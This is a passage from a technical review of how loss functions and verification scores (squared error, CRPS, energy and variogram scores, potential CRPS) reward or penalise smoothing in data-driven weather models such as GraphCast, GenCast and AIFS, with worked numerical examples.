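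- A filtered MSE ignores small features once they become unpredictable. Kochkov and colleagues compared HRES forecasts with ERA5 to find the lead time at which the relative error at each wavenumber passed 0.12. They then filtered those wavenumbers out of both the forecast and the analysis before calculating the MSE.
- A spectrum loss compares the total amplitude at each wavenumber with that of ERA5, regardless of where the features are.
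- A bias loss averages the errors over several forecasts before squaring them, so it penalises errors that recur.

The filter removes the reward for damping unpredictable features but leaves their strength unconstrained, and the spectrum loss constrains it. AMSE does both in one formula and still rewards coherence at small scales, where the filtered MSE does not. NeuralGCM's losses also require developers to choose an error threshold, wavenumber limits and weights. The weight on the main MSE term was 20, and the weight on each spectrum term was 0.1. Kochkov and colleagues still found that the spectrum terms made forecasts sharper, possibly because the physics-based core passes energy from large scales to small ones.

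Subich and colleagues point out that this core makes it hard to tell which part of NeuralGCM prevents smoothing. In an experiment that partly answers the question, Kochkov and colleagues trained a coarse version of the model on plain MSE. This lowered its RMSE by several percent but made its spectrum worse as the forecast went on, so the physics-based core was not enough to preserve the spectrum on its own. Even with all three losses, the finest version of NeuralGCM was sharper than GraphCast and Pangu-Weather but blurrier than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts.

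### Smoothing and the growth of small errors

Small errors also grow at different rates in data-driven and physics-based models. In a physics-based model, tiny errors grow fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones, so making the initial errors a thousand times smaller extends a useful forecast by much less than one might expect. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig (2026) found that none of the AI models they tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way. Some showed rapid early growth, but only because of numerical noise.

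Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that the main cause is training data that leave out fast, small-scale processes, rather than smoothing, even though a model that damps small features might also damp small errors. They tested this with Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations that links 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, to 256 fast ones. They trained networks with the same design on squared error, but varied which variables the data included and how far apart in time the samples were.

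Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals made accurate forecasts in which small errors grew slowly. In networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, small errors grew rapidly, as they do in the original equations, but the forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. All the networks used the same loss, so training on squared error doesn't by itself remove the butterfly effect.

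This experiment is a weaker test of smoothing than it seems, because changing the data also changes how much averaging results from training on squared error. With every variable included and a very short step, the current state almost completely determines the next one, so there are hardly any alternative outcomes to average and squared error causes little smoothing. When the fast variables are missing, several outcomes are possible and the network learns their mean.

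Models that produce sharp forecasts are better evidence that smoothing isn't the main reason for the missing butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained diffusion models, which generate possible outcomes instead of an average, on output from a simple climate model. The models lost little small-scale power but still lacked the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig had found the same for GenCast. Restoring realistic power, as AMSE does, may therefore leave a model's error growth unrealistic.

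Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own. With the 24-hour network, the anomaly correlation for Z500 stayed above 0.6 for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. With the one-hour network, small errors grew much faster, but the correlation stayed above 0.6 for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both changes to the finer time sampling of the training data. However, the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, and each step adds its own error, which could also explain the loss of skill. At the smallest scales, its forecasts also differed from one another by more than ERA5's own variability allows.

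If the explanation is right, data-driven models are accurate partly because they learn the average effect of small-scale processes without reproducing the rapid error growth those processes cause. This could lower the RMSE of large-scale forecasts even after a correction for smoothing. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it explains data-driven models' lead over physics-based models, which also depends on how well the physics-based models approximate processes too small for their grids.

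## Probabilistic scores and what they miss

Squared error rewards smoothing when a single map has to represent all the possible outcomes, but each member of an ensemble can show a different outcome. The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the forecast probabilities with what happened. CRPS penalises an ensemble of identical smooth members, but it scores each location separately, so an ensemble can have an excellent CRPS even if none of its members' maps look like real weather.

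### Two ways to calculate CRPS

Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower. Once the temperature y is known, the correct answer is 0 for every z below y and 1 for every other z. CRPS adds up the squared difference between the two over all temperatures:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{z\ge y\}\right)^2dz$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and colleagues also give an equivalent form, where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution:

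$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

For an ensemble, the first term is the mean absolute error of the members, and the second is half the mean absolute difference between members. The score has the same units as the forecast variable, and lower is better.

Suppose three members forecast 10, 12 and 17 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 11 °C. F rises by a third at each member's value, which gives the first form:

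| Range (°C) | Forecast probability F | Correct answer | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 11 to 12 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 12 to 17 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/9 |

The total is 10/9, or 1.11 °C. For the second form, the members' errors are 1, 1 and 6 °C, which average 2.67 °C. The mean difference over all nine pairings of members, including each member with itself, is 28/9 °C. Subtracting half of that, 1.56 °C, from 2.67 °C gives the same total of 1.11 °C.

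If all three members forecast their mean, 13 °C, the second term would be zero and the CRPS would be 2 °C, the absolute error of the mean. The CRPS of a deterministic forecast, which has only one member, is likewise its absolute error. Forecasting the median minimises the expected absolute error, so CRPS alone does not prevent smoothing in deterministic forecasts. Potential CRPS and lagged ensembles avoid this by first turning the single forecast into a distribution.

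### Why identical smooth members score badly

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity. If the outcome Y has the distribution G, the expected score is

$$E[\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)]=\int\left(F(z)-G(z)\right)^2dz+\int G(z)\left(1-G(z)\right)dz$$

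The forecast appears only in the first term, which is zero only when F equals G. This is the earlier proof for squared error, applied at each temperature z. Squared error still favours the mean, but here it is the mean of zeros and ones, which is a probability.

The next table gives the expected CRPS when the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
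|---|---|
| Very large ensemble with the right spread | 1.69 °C |
| All members equal to the mean | 2.39 °C |
| All members equal to one realistic outcome | 3.39 °C |

The identical smooth members score 41% worse than the ensemble with the right spread, but they still beat a single realistic forecast by a factor of √2, the same as under RMSE. CRPS therefore removes the advantage of smoothing only when the realistic forecasts come as an ensemble.

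### Correcting for ensemble size

The ordinary formula penalizes small ensembles because pairing each member with itself lowers the average difference between members. An ensemble of M members drawn from the right distribution has an expected CRPS 1 + 1/M times that of a very large one. In the example above, two such members have an expected CRPS of 2.54 °C, worse than the 2.39 °C for identical members. The two-member ensemble with the best expected score has only 38% of the right spread.

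This matters for training, because developers often use only two members to save computing. They can correct the bias with the fair CRPS, which leaves out the pairings of a member with itself:

$$\mathrm{fCRPS}=\frac1M\sum_j|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

The fair score's expected value does not depend on M if the members are independent draws from the same distribution. For the three-member example it is 0.33 °C. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe a flaw in the fair score in *AIFS-CRPS*. If every member but one matches the outcome exactly, the last member can take any value without penalty. They therefore trained their model on an "almost fair" score, which combines 95% fair CRPS with 5% ordinary CRPS.

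### Ensemble spread and the error of the mean

In a reliable ensemble, the members differ from their mean by about as much as the real weather does. Meteorologists check this with the ratio of spread to error. Spread is the square root of the average variance among the members, and error is the RMSE of the ensemble mean. The mean of a finite ensemble has some extra random error, so the ratio needs a correction:

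$$\text{ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}}\times\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{RMSE of the ensemble mean}}$$

Without the correction, a perfect ensemble would have a ratio of 0.94 with eight members and 0.99 with 50. A corrected ratio below 1 means that the ensemble is overconfident, and one above 1 means that it is too uncertain. A ratio of 1 does not prove skill, because an ensemble of maps drawn at random from past years would also have a ratio of 1. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) note in *GenCast* that checking forecasts against a single analysis favours too little spread at short lead times, because it ignores the uncertainty in the analysis.

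RMSE is a sound score for the ensemble mean because the mean minimizes expected squared error. The mean should get smoother as the members diverge. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, built an ensemble from 29 separately trained networks and found that the mean lost small-scale power with lead time, while the spectra of the individual members stayed constant. A low RMSE for the mean therefore does not imply that the members are too smooth.

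Comparing an ensemble mean with a single run is unfair. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) compares the mean of a data-driven ensemble with both ECMWF's ensemble mean and HRES, which is a single run. For 2020, the data-driven mean's average anomaly correlation was 0.080 higher than that of HRES but only 0.022 higher than that of ECMWF's ensemble mean. ECMWF's ensemble mean therefore beat HRES by 0.058, nearly three quarters of the data-driven mean's lead.

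### Data-driven ensembles

Developers have two main ways to train a model that produces realistic members. One is diffusion, which GenCast uses. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it in several passes into a weather map for 12 hours ahead, guided by the two previous maps. Different noise gives a different member. The other way is to feed random numbers into an ordinary network and train it on CRPS. This needs only one pass per step, so it is much faster.

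GenCast had a significantly lower CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets in 2019, where a target is one combination of variable, height and lead time. Neighbouring targets are closely related, so these comparisons are not independent. GenCast's ensemble mean also had a significantly lower RMSE on 82% of targets. The individual members stayed sharp out to 15 days, while their mean was about as blurry as a GraphCast forecast.

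Price and colleagues also made an ensemble from GraphCast by perturbing its starting conditions. GraphCast has a lower RMSE than HRES on most variables, but this ensemble had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's on only 27% of targets, mostly at short lead times. A model with a lower RMSE for single forecasts therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better ensemble. The perturbations were partly improvised and the ensemble was overconfident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well GraphCast predicts the large-scale flow.

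AIFS-CRPS gives a more direct test of the training loss, because its design largely follows the deterministic AIFS. Its members kept the small-scale detail that the version trained on MSE lost with lead time. From February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS beat ECMWF's ensemble by 5% to 20% for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, though it was often worse at 100 hPa and above. Both ensembles started from the same states and were verified against ECMWF's own analysis, so a mismatch between analyses can't explain the lead. For Z500 outside the tropics, AIFS-CRPS had too much spread, probably because the starting perturbations were designed for the IFS, which has larger errors.

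Later models improved on these results or needed less computation to obtain them. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a model from Google DeepMind. Sonny-ENS runs on a 1.5° grid and took 2.7 days to train on one graphics processor. It creates ensemble members by randomly switching off parts of the network.

| Model | Compared with | Targets with lower CRPS |
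|---|---|---|
| GenCast | ECMWF's ensemble, 2019 | 97.4% |
| FGN | GenCast, 2023 | 99.9% |
| Sonny-ENS | ECMWF's ensemble, 2022 | 96% |

FGN's CRPS averaged 6.5% lower than GenCast's, and Sonny-ENS's averaged 8.3% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble over days 1 to 10. The second figure is less certain at short range, because Cheon scored both ensembles against ERA5 and only Sonny-ENS started from it. Starting Sonny-ENS from ECMWF's operational analysis instead raised its CRPS by 9% to 14% at day 1, but by less than 1.5% after day 10. Sonny-ENS's corrected spread-error ratio averaged 0.99.

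Developers can also convert an existing deterministic model into a probabilistic one. In *Xaurora*, Walt, Kofinas and colleagues (2026) added randomness to a small version of Aurora and retrained it on fair CRPS, which brought its scores close to those of the best ensembles.

### Good scores at every point, but unrealistic maps

Suppose someone shuffles the members' values in a perfect ensemble separately at each grid point. Every point keeps the same set of values, so the CRPS, the RMSE of the ensemble mean and the spread-error ratio do not change. But neighbouring values in each map now come from different members, so the fronts and storms turn into noise.

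The shuffled ensemble would mislead anyone who needs a forecast for more than one location. In the earlier example, a storm will hit either town A or town B, and the two are equally likely. Half the members of a good ensemble show it at A and the other half at B. After shuffling, a quarter of the members show a storm at both towns and a quarter show none. An emergency service covering both towns would see a 75% chance of having to respond, when the true chance is 100%. An ensemble can also mismatch variables in this way. *Vernier* (2026) points out that an ensemble can have well-calibrated eastward and northward winds but combine them wrongly, which gives the wrong wind speeds and directions.

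The same weakness can leave smoothing unpenalized. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, scored ensembles of sine waves with random positions against a sine wave of fixed wavelength. The fair CRPS was the same whatever the wavelength of the forecasts. An ensemble of only broad, smooth waves can therefore score as well as one with realistic detail, as long as the values at each point vary by the right amount.

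In practice, training on pointwise CRPS more often seems to add noise. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, a version of the model trained this way had too much small-scale power in precipitation and visibly noisy Z500 maps. Its ensemble was also overconfident, with a spread-error ratio of 0.75 to 0.89 by day 15. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) instead describes too little small-scale power in CRPS-trained models. Both faults are possible because pointwise CRPS hardly constrains small scales.

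FGN largely avoided the problem despite its pointwise loss. Alet and colleagues think this is because all the randomness in a forecast step comes from 32 numbers that affect the whole globe at once. The network can't vary its 87 million output values independently, so the easiest way to get the right spread everywhere may be to learn how the values vary together. To check this, they averaged the forecasts over areas 120 to 3,828 km across before calculating CRPS, and FGN still beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets. But some of its humidity maps contained faint honeycomb patterns matching the network's internal mesh, so the design does not guarantee realistic maps.

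### The Nordic experiment

The choice of loss matters more on a fine grid because the forecast contains more small-scale detail that can be wrong. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*, compared three versions of Bris, a model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries and a 31 km grid elsewhere. They trained one version on MSE, one on pointwise CRPS, and one on pointwise CRPS plus a spectral term. The spectral term splits each regional map into waves and calculates the CRPS of each wave's coefficient, which represents the wave's strength and position. The reference was MEPS, the physics-based ensemble that the Nordic weather services run.

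In a rainfall forecast for 8 June 2025, the MSE version blurred separate showers into widespread light rain. The pointwise version produced local showers but surrounded them with noise. The version with the spectral term came closest to the banded showers in MEPS. Average spectra for June 2025 showed the same pattern. For wind, the MSE version had too little power at intermediate and smaller scales, while the pointwise version had too much, mainly below about 10 km. The version with the spectral term stayed close to MEPS, with a modest loss of power at the smallest scales after 60 hours.

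The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the pointwise version skipped the final multi-step training. That training can reduce noise, as it did for GraphCast with the adjusted loss, so the spectral term may not explain all of the difference.

Nordhagen and colleagues then scored the spectral version against 254 Norwegian weather stations from April 2025 to March 2026. Its fair CRPS was 13% lower than that of MEPS for 2 m temperature and 10% lower for sea-level pressure, but less than 1% lower for wind and precipitation. The spectral version therefore produced realistic detail while scoring at least as well as the physics-based ensemble.

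The model still had less spread than MEPS for all four variables. Station measurements make the spread look smaller relative to the error, because they include local effects that a grid cell can't represent, and these increase the error but not the spread. But the spread was too small even on the training data. The developers mainly blame the lack of perturbed starting states, and suspect that the model also overfitted its five years of regional data.

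### Scores for whole maps

One remedy is to transform the forecasts and the outcome in the same way and then apply a proper score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) sets out this principle, which covers both the area averages used for FGN and the spectral term in Bris. Another is to score the whole map at once. The energy score does this by replacing the absolute differences in CRPS with distances between maps:

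$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac1M\sum_j\lVert x_j-y\rVert-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j,k}\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert$$

Here x_j and y are whole maps, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all grid points. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the energy score is that day's RMSE multiplied by a constant. It therefore has the same bias toward smooth deterministic forecasts.

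The variogram score compares differences between pairs of points, a and b:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{a<b}\left(|y_a-y_b|^p-\frac1M\sum_j|x_{j,a}-x_{j,b}|^p\right)^2$$

The power p is usually 0.5 or 1, according to *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017). The next table shows the scores for large ensembles in the two towns, with p = 1 and storm winds of 30 m/s.

| Ensemble | CRPS at each town | Energy score | Variogram score |
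|---|---|---|---|
| Each member has the storm at one town | 7.5 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Same values, shuffled | 7.5 | 12.8 | 225 |
| Every member has 15 m/s at both towns | 15 | 21.2 | 900 |

All three scores penalise the smooth ensemble, but only the energy and variogram scores detect the shuffling.

However, adding the same amount to every value leaves the variogram score unchanged, as *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) notes, so a forecast that is 5 °C too warm everywhere can still get a perfect score. The old S1 score missed such errors for the same reason. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, and evaluators need to use it alongside a score that depends on the values themselves.

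The energy score is strictly proper, but on a large map it can barely penalize the wrong spatial structure. With 100 independent pairs of towns instead of one, the expected energy scores of the good and shuffled ensembles would differ by only about 0.06%. The distance between two maps then depends almost entirely on how much the values vary at each point, which shuffling does not change. The smooth ensemble would still score 41% worse than the good one. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) cites several studies that found the energy score too sensitive to performance at individual points.

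In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) trained small versions of AIFS-CRPS with twelve losses. Pointwise CRPS and the energy score for the whole map both constrained small-scale variability poorly. Losses that treated different scales separately gave more realistic spectra, and how heavily a loss weighted each scale mattered at least as much as which score it used. Realistic spectra were harder to achieve for Z500 than for wind and temperature.

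ECMWF's operational AIFS ensemble now uses one of these losses, which Lang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The loss smooths the forecasts and the analysis, then calculates CRPS separately for the smoothed maps and for the detail that smoothing removed. In their tests, a model trained this way had almost exactly the same CRPS as one trained on the pointwise score, so CRPS alone would not have shown that its small-scale variability was closer to that of ERA5.

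## Comparing smooth and sharp forecasts on equal terms

GraphCast had a lower RMSE than HRES on 90.3% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time that Lam and colleagues tested. Part of that lead comes from smoothing, because training on squared error made GraphCast's forecasts smoother than those of HRES. To find out how much, researchers have either smoothed the physics-based forecast too or used a score that smoothing affects differently. The smoother model still does better on some of these tests, but worse on others.

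### Blurring both forecasts

Lam and colleagues blurred each model's forecasts with filters fitted to that model. They split every forecast into spherical harmonics and multiplied all harmonics with the same total wavenumber by one filter weight. For each variable, height and lead time, they chose the weights that minimised the MSE of forecasts for 2017. They then applied the same weights to forecasts for 2018, so that they tested the filters on data not used to fit them.

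The error at a given scale is lowest when the amplitude ratio R equals the coherence C, so the best weight at wavenumber k is

$$b(k)=\frac{C(k)}{R(k)}$$

A forecast with realistic amplitude and a coherence of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.6, while one that already has the ideal damping gets a weight of 1, which leaves it unchanged. For this reason, HRES generally needed more blurring than GraphCast. Both models needed more at longer lead times.

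With both models blurred, GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 88.0% of the targets, about 32 fewer targets than before. But a count of wins is a poor measure of the size of its lead, which generally narrowed. Suppose that at some scale a sharp model has realistic amplitude and a coherence of 0.6, while a smooth model has an amplitude ratio and a coherence that are both 0.65. The smooth model's RMSE is 15% lower than the sharp model's before blurring and 5% lower afterwards.

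The filters also appear to remove false features that GraphCast's internal mesh adds to Z500 at wavelengths of about 100 km. This helped GraphCast only slightly, because such short waves contribute little to the RMSE of Z500.

A more serious weakness is that each filter applies the same smoothing everywhere. Mountains and coastlines create temperature differences that a model can predict in detail, but a filter that removes unpredictable features blurs these differences too. Lam and colleagues therefore consider the method less effective for 2 m temperature.

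The filters also treat all dates alike. Suppose a feature is fully predictable on half the dates and completely unpredictable on the rest. A single run of a perfect physics-based model has an MSE of 0 on the predictable dates and twice the feature's variance on the others, so its average MSE equals the variance. The best fixed filter halves the feature's amplitude on every date, which lowers the average to 0.75 times the variance. A network that distinguishes the two kinds of date can keep the feature on the predictable ones and remove it on the others, which lowers the average to 0.5 times the variance. Its forecast would then beat the filtered physics-based one without containing any more information about the weather.

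This possibility also affects how to interpret an experiment in which Lam and colleagues blurred versions of GraphCast trained on forecasts of different lengths. Blurring helped the versions trained on shorter forecasts more, and it generally helped only at lead times beyond those covered in training. Even after blurring, the versions trained on longer forecasts had lower RMSE. Lam and colleagues conclude that training on longer forecasts improves more than the amount of blur, but it may also have taught the network when and where to blur.

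### Making the physics-based model equally smooth

Selz and colleagues propose rescaling one model's spectrum to match the other's. In their poster, they make ECMWF's control run as smooth as the data-driven model before comparing the errors. The simplest way is to multiply the control run's waves at each wavenumber by the square root of the ratio of the data-driven model's power to the control run's. Unlike optimal blurring, this requires no fitting to past outcomes.

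Once the two forecasts have the same power P_f at every scale, the difference between their errors depends only on coherence:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{physics}}-\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{data}}=2\sum_k\sqrt{P_f(k)\,P_o(k)}\,\left[C_{\text{data}}(k)-C_{\text{physics}}(k)\right]$$

P_o is again the power of the analysis. A data-driven model that still has the lower error must therefore have the higher coherence, at least at the scales that matter most.

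The next table shows the results of applying each treatment to the two models with coherences of 0.6 and 0.65. The RMSE is in units of the real amplitude at that scale.

| Treatment | RMSE of the sharp model | RMSE of the smooth model | Lead of the smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.894 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Best blur for each model | 0.800 | 0.760 | 5.0% |
| Sharp model made as smooth as the other | 0.802 | 0.760 | 5.2% |
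| Smooth model given realistic amplitude | 0.894 | 0.837 | 6.5% |

The three corrections give similar answers, so the choice between them matters much less than making some correction.

In *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models*, Selz and colleagues examined winds at 300 hPa, about 9 km up, in forecasts of up to ten days from GraphCast, GenCast, two versions of Aurora and all four of Pangu-Weather's networks. They found that low effective resolution improves squared-error scores by reducing the double penalty, especially at longer lead times. However, rescaling can't correct for smoothing that varies with the weather, because such smoothing raises coherence as well as reducing power.

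### Ensembles of forecasts started at successive times

Smoothing makes forecasts more alike, which is a disadvantage in an ensemble. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to test deterministic models. It combines forecasts for the same moment that started at different times, a method that dates from 1983, and scores the resulting lagged ensemble with CRPS.

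Each ensemble had nine members, started 12 hours apart. For a nominal lead time of five days, the members' actual lead times ran from three to seven days. Four members started after the nominal start time, so the method can only be used to test forecasts of past weather. Its advantage is that it treats every model the same way, with no choices about how to perturb the starting state.

Brenowitz and colleagues applied it to forecasts from January to October 2018, with ERA5 as the truth. When scored as single forecasts of Z500 and T850, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had a lower RMSE than HRES, and GraphCast's advantage grew with lead time. When scored as lagged ensembles, all three models were virtually tied on CRPS. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for Z500 at many lead times, even though GraphCast had the lower RMSE.

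The ensemble means of all three models also had nearly the same RMSE. Averaging nine HRES forecasts removes many of their unpredictable features, but GraphCast's forecasts already lacked some of these, so averaging improved them less. GraphCast's members also differed less from one another, relative to the error of their mean, than the other models' members did.

To find out whether multi-step training was responsible, Brenowitz and colleagues trained versions of SFNO on runs of one to eleven six-hour steps. Training on longer runs substantially lowered the RMSE of single T850 forecasts but improved CRPS much less, because the ensemble spread collapsed. Separately, they found that versions with a finer internal grid had more spread but were not significantly more skilful. Both the training objective and the network's design can therefore affect how much a model smooths.

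Of two unbiased forecasts with the same activity, the one with the higher correlation has the lower RMSE. As long as the weather remains partly predictable, a model can therefore have better deterministic skill at long lead times without artificially reducing variance. Brenowitz and colleagues write that any model with better skill at those lead times achieves it by artificially reducing variance, which is too strong.

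Lagged ensembles can tie on CRPS even when one model's forecasts are more informative, because CRPS penalises a smooth model for its ensemble's lack of spread. When Subich and colleagues retrained GraphCast to produce sharper forecasts, its ensemble spread improved, so the original model's smoothing may have hidden a lead over HRES. But verifying against ERA5 favoured the data-driven models, because their forecasts had started from ERA5. Brenowitz and colleagues left out lead times below two days, where this advantage mattered most.

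The method also makes forecasts look better than they are, because some members have shorter lead times than the forecast they represent. At day five, the lagged ensemble of HRES had a lower CRPS on average than ECMWF's real ensemble, although the two scores rose and fell together from one date to the next.

### Potential CRPS

Gneiting and colleagues avoid mixing lead times by turning each single forecast into a probability distribution, based on the outcomes that followed the model's forecasts at the same place and lead time. Potential CRPS is the average CRPS of these distributions.

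The method finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, subject to the constraint that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower probability of high values. Statisticians call this method isotonic distributional regression, because isotonic means "keeping the same order".

Suppose a model predicted 2, 6, 10 and 14 °C for four dates, and the actual temperatures were 5, 9, 7 and 11 °C. For any temperature z, the method marks each date 1 if the outcome was z or lower, and 0 otherwise. The marks should never rise as the forecast rises. Where they do, the method replaces the out-of-order neighbouring marks with their average.

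| Temperature z | Marks for forecasts of 2, 6, 10 and 14 °C | Fitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 °C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 to 7 °C | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 7 to 9 °C | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, ½, ½, 0 |
| 9 to 11 °C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 11 °C and above | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The forecasts of 6 and 10 °C therefore each become an equal chance of 7 or 9 °C, which gives a CRPS of 0.5 °C on both dates. The other two forecasts become certain predictions of 5 and 11 °C, which were correct and so score zero. The potential CRPS is the average over the four dates, 0.25 °C. A forecast that gave the four observed temperatures equal probability every time would score 1.25 °C.

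Halving the forecast anomalies around the average of 8 °C gives forecasts of 5, 7, 9 and 11 °C. The RMSE falls from 3.0 to 1.4 °C, but the potential CRPS stays at 0.25 °C because the forecasts are in the same order. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the forecasts at a point leaves the potential CRPS unchanged, so it doesn't reward simple damping. It is also unaffected by constant bias, so it measures how good a forecast could be after correction.

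Four dates are far too few in practice, since the fit reproduces two of the outcomes exactly. Gneiting and colleagues used about 730 forecasts for each grid point and lead time. Fitting and scoring on the same data makes the result slightly too good, but this is roughly offset by the fact that a real ensemble has information that a single forecast lacks. For HRES, potential CRPS was close to the CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble, though somewhat lower at day one and higher at days seven and ten.

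### The WeatherBench 2 results

Gneiting and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on the WeatherBench 2 forecasts for 2020, at lead times of one, three, five, seven and ten days. All three models started from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against it. GraphCast had a lower potential CRPS than HRES for sea-level pressure, 2 m temperature and 10 m wind speed at every lead time. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind but did worse for temperature.

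These results help explain why the information error of GraphCast's surface forecasts was no lower than that of ECMWF's forecasts. Damping raises information error but can't change potential CRPS, so GraphCast's surface anomalies are most likely too weak but follow the weather more closely than those of HRES.

The measure doesn't automatically favour data-driven models. When Gneiting and colleagues applied it to three-day T850 forecasts from the first WeatherBench, the physics-based models scored clearly better than the early neural network.

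*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora over land outside Antarctica for 2022. All four models again started from ECMWF's analysis. At day one, HRES had slightly lower MSE and potential CRPS than the other three for both temperature and wind speed. At longer lead times, Aurora had the best temperature forecasts, followed by GraphCast.

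GraphCast's lead at day one in 2020 therefore doesn't hold everywhere. The earlier comparison covered oceans as well as land and used a 1.5° grid instead of a quarter-degree one. HRES might do relatively better where coastlines and mountains matter, but this explanation is a guess because the studies also cover different years.

At lead times beyond a week, the best model for wind speed depended on the score. GraphCast had the lowest MSE, but Aurora had the lowest potential CRPS. GraphCast's winds were apparently closer to the amplitude that minimises squared error, while Aurora's separated windy days from calm ones better.

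### Which models the tests favour

Potential CRPS removes the reward for damping all anomalies at a point, but it still rewards a model for forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that two models have exactly the same knowledge and 60% of the weather's variance is predictable. One produces a single realistic forecast, and the other produces the conditional mean. If all the quantities follow bell curves and the weather has a variance of 1, the scores are as follows:

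| Score | Realistic model | Conditional mean |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| RMSE after the best uniform damping | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Potential CRPS | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| CRPS of a large ensemble | 0.36 | 0.50 |

A neutral test would give the models equal scores. The realistic model scores 41% worse on RMSE and still 26% worse on potential CRPS. The gap remains because the realistic forecast contains unpredictable features that change the order of the forecasts at a point, and no increasing function can remove these features. The conditional mean scores worse in the last row because that row compares an ensemble of many realistic forecasts with an ensemble of identical copies of the conditional mean.

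Real models are less extreme than these two. GraphCast is only partly smoothed, and HRES starts from a better estimate than an average ensemble member. A lagged ensemble of a smooth model also has some spread, because its members start from different initial conditions. But each comparison should still be biased in the same direction as in the extreme case. GraphCast's lead in potential CRPS probably overstates how much more information its forecasts contain than those of HRES, and the tie between the lagged ensembles probably understates the difference.

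Potential CRPS also does not measure whether a map is realistic. Doubling the anomalies at every other grid point and halving them at the rest would turn a weather map into a chequerboard without changing the score. Gneiting and colleagues recommend additional tools for judging whether a forecast is consistent across places, times and variables.

### The choice of reference analysis

The choice of analysis used as the truth can change how the same forecasts rank. Gneiting and colleagues compared HRES with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ERA5, first using ERA5 as the truth and then ECMWF's operational analysis. For sea-level pressure and wind speed, GraphCast generally ranked first and HRES last under both analyses. For 2 m temperature, the order depended on the analysis, and at very many grid points the scores of HRES and the data-driven models did not differ statistically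 significantly.

Starting forecasts from ERA5 improved their scores when ERA5 also served as the truth, most of all for GraphCast's 2 m temperature at day one. When the operational analysis served as the truth, neither starting point was consistently better; the operational analysis matched the truth, but ERA5 uses later observations.

Many studies avoid the mismatch by scoring each model against the analysis it started from. Gneiting and colleagues tested this convention by scoring two versions of each data-driven model, each against its own analysis. They measured skill as the reduction in potential CRPS relative to climatology. The two versions differed in skill by no more than 0.018 in 29 of 30 comparisons, which they take as evidence that both analyses are adequate.

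The remaining comparison was Pangu-Weather's 2 m temperature at day one, where skill was 0.843 for the operational version and 0.865 for the ERA5 version. The ERA5 version's potential CRPS was therefore about 14% lower, assuming that climatology scored the same against both analyses. If a data-driven model uses ERA5 and HRES uses its own analysis, the data-driven model could show a large lead at day one for reasons unrelated to smoothing or skill.

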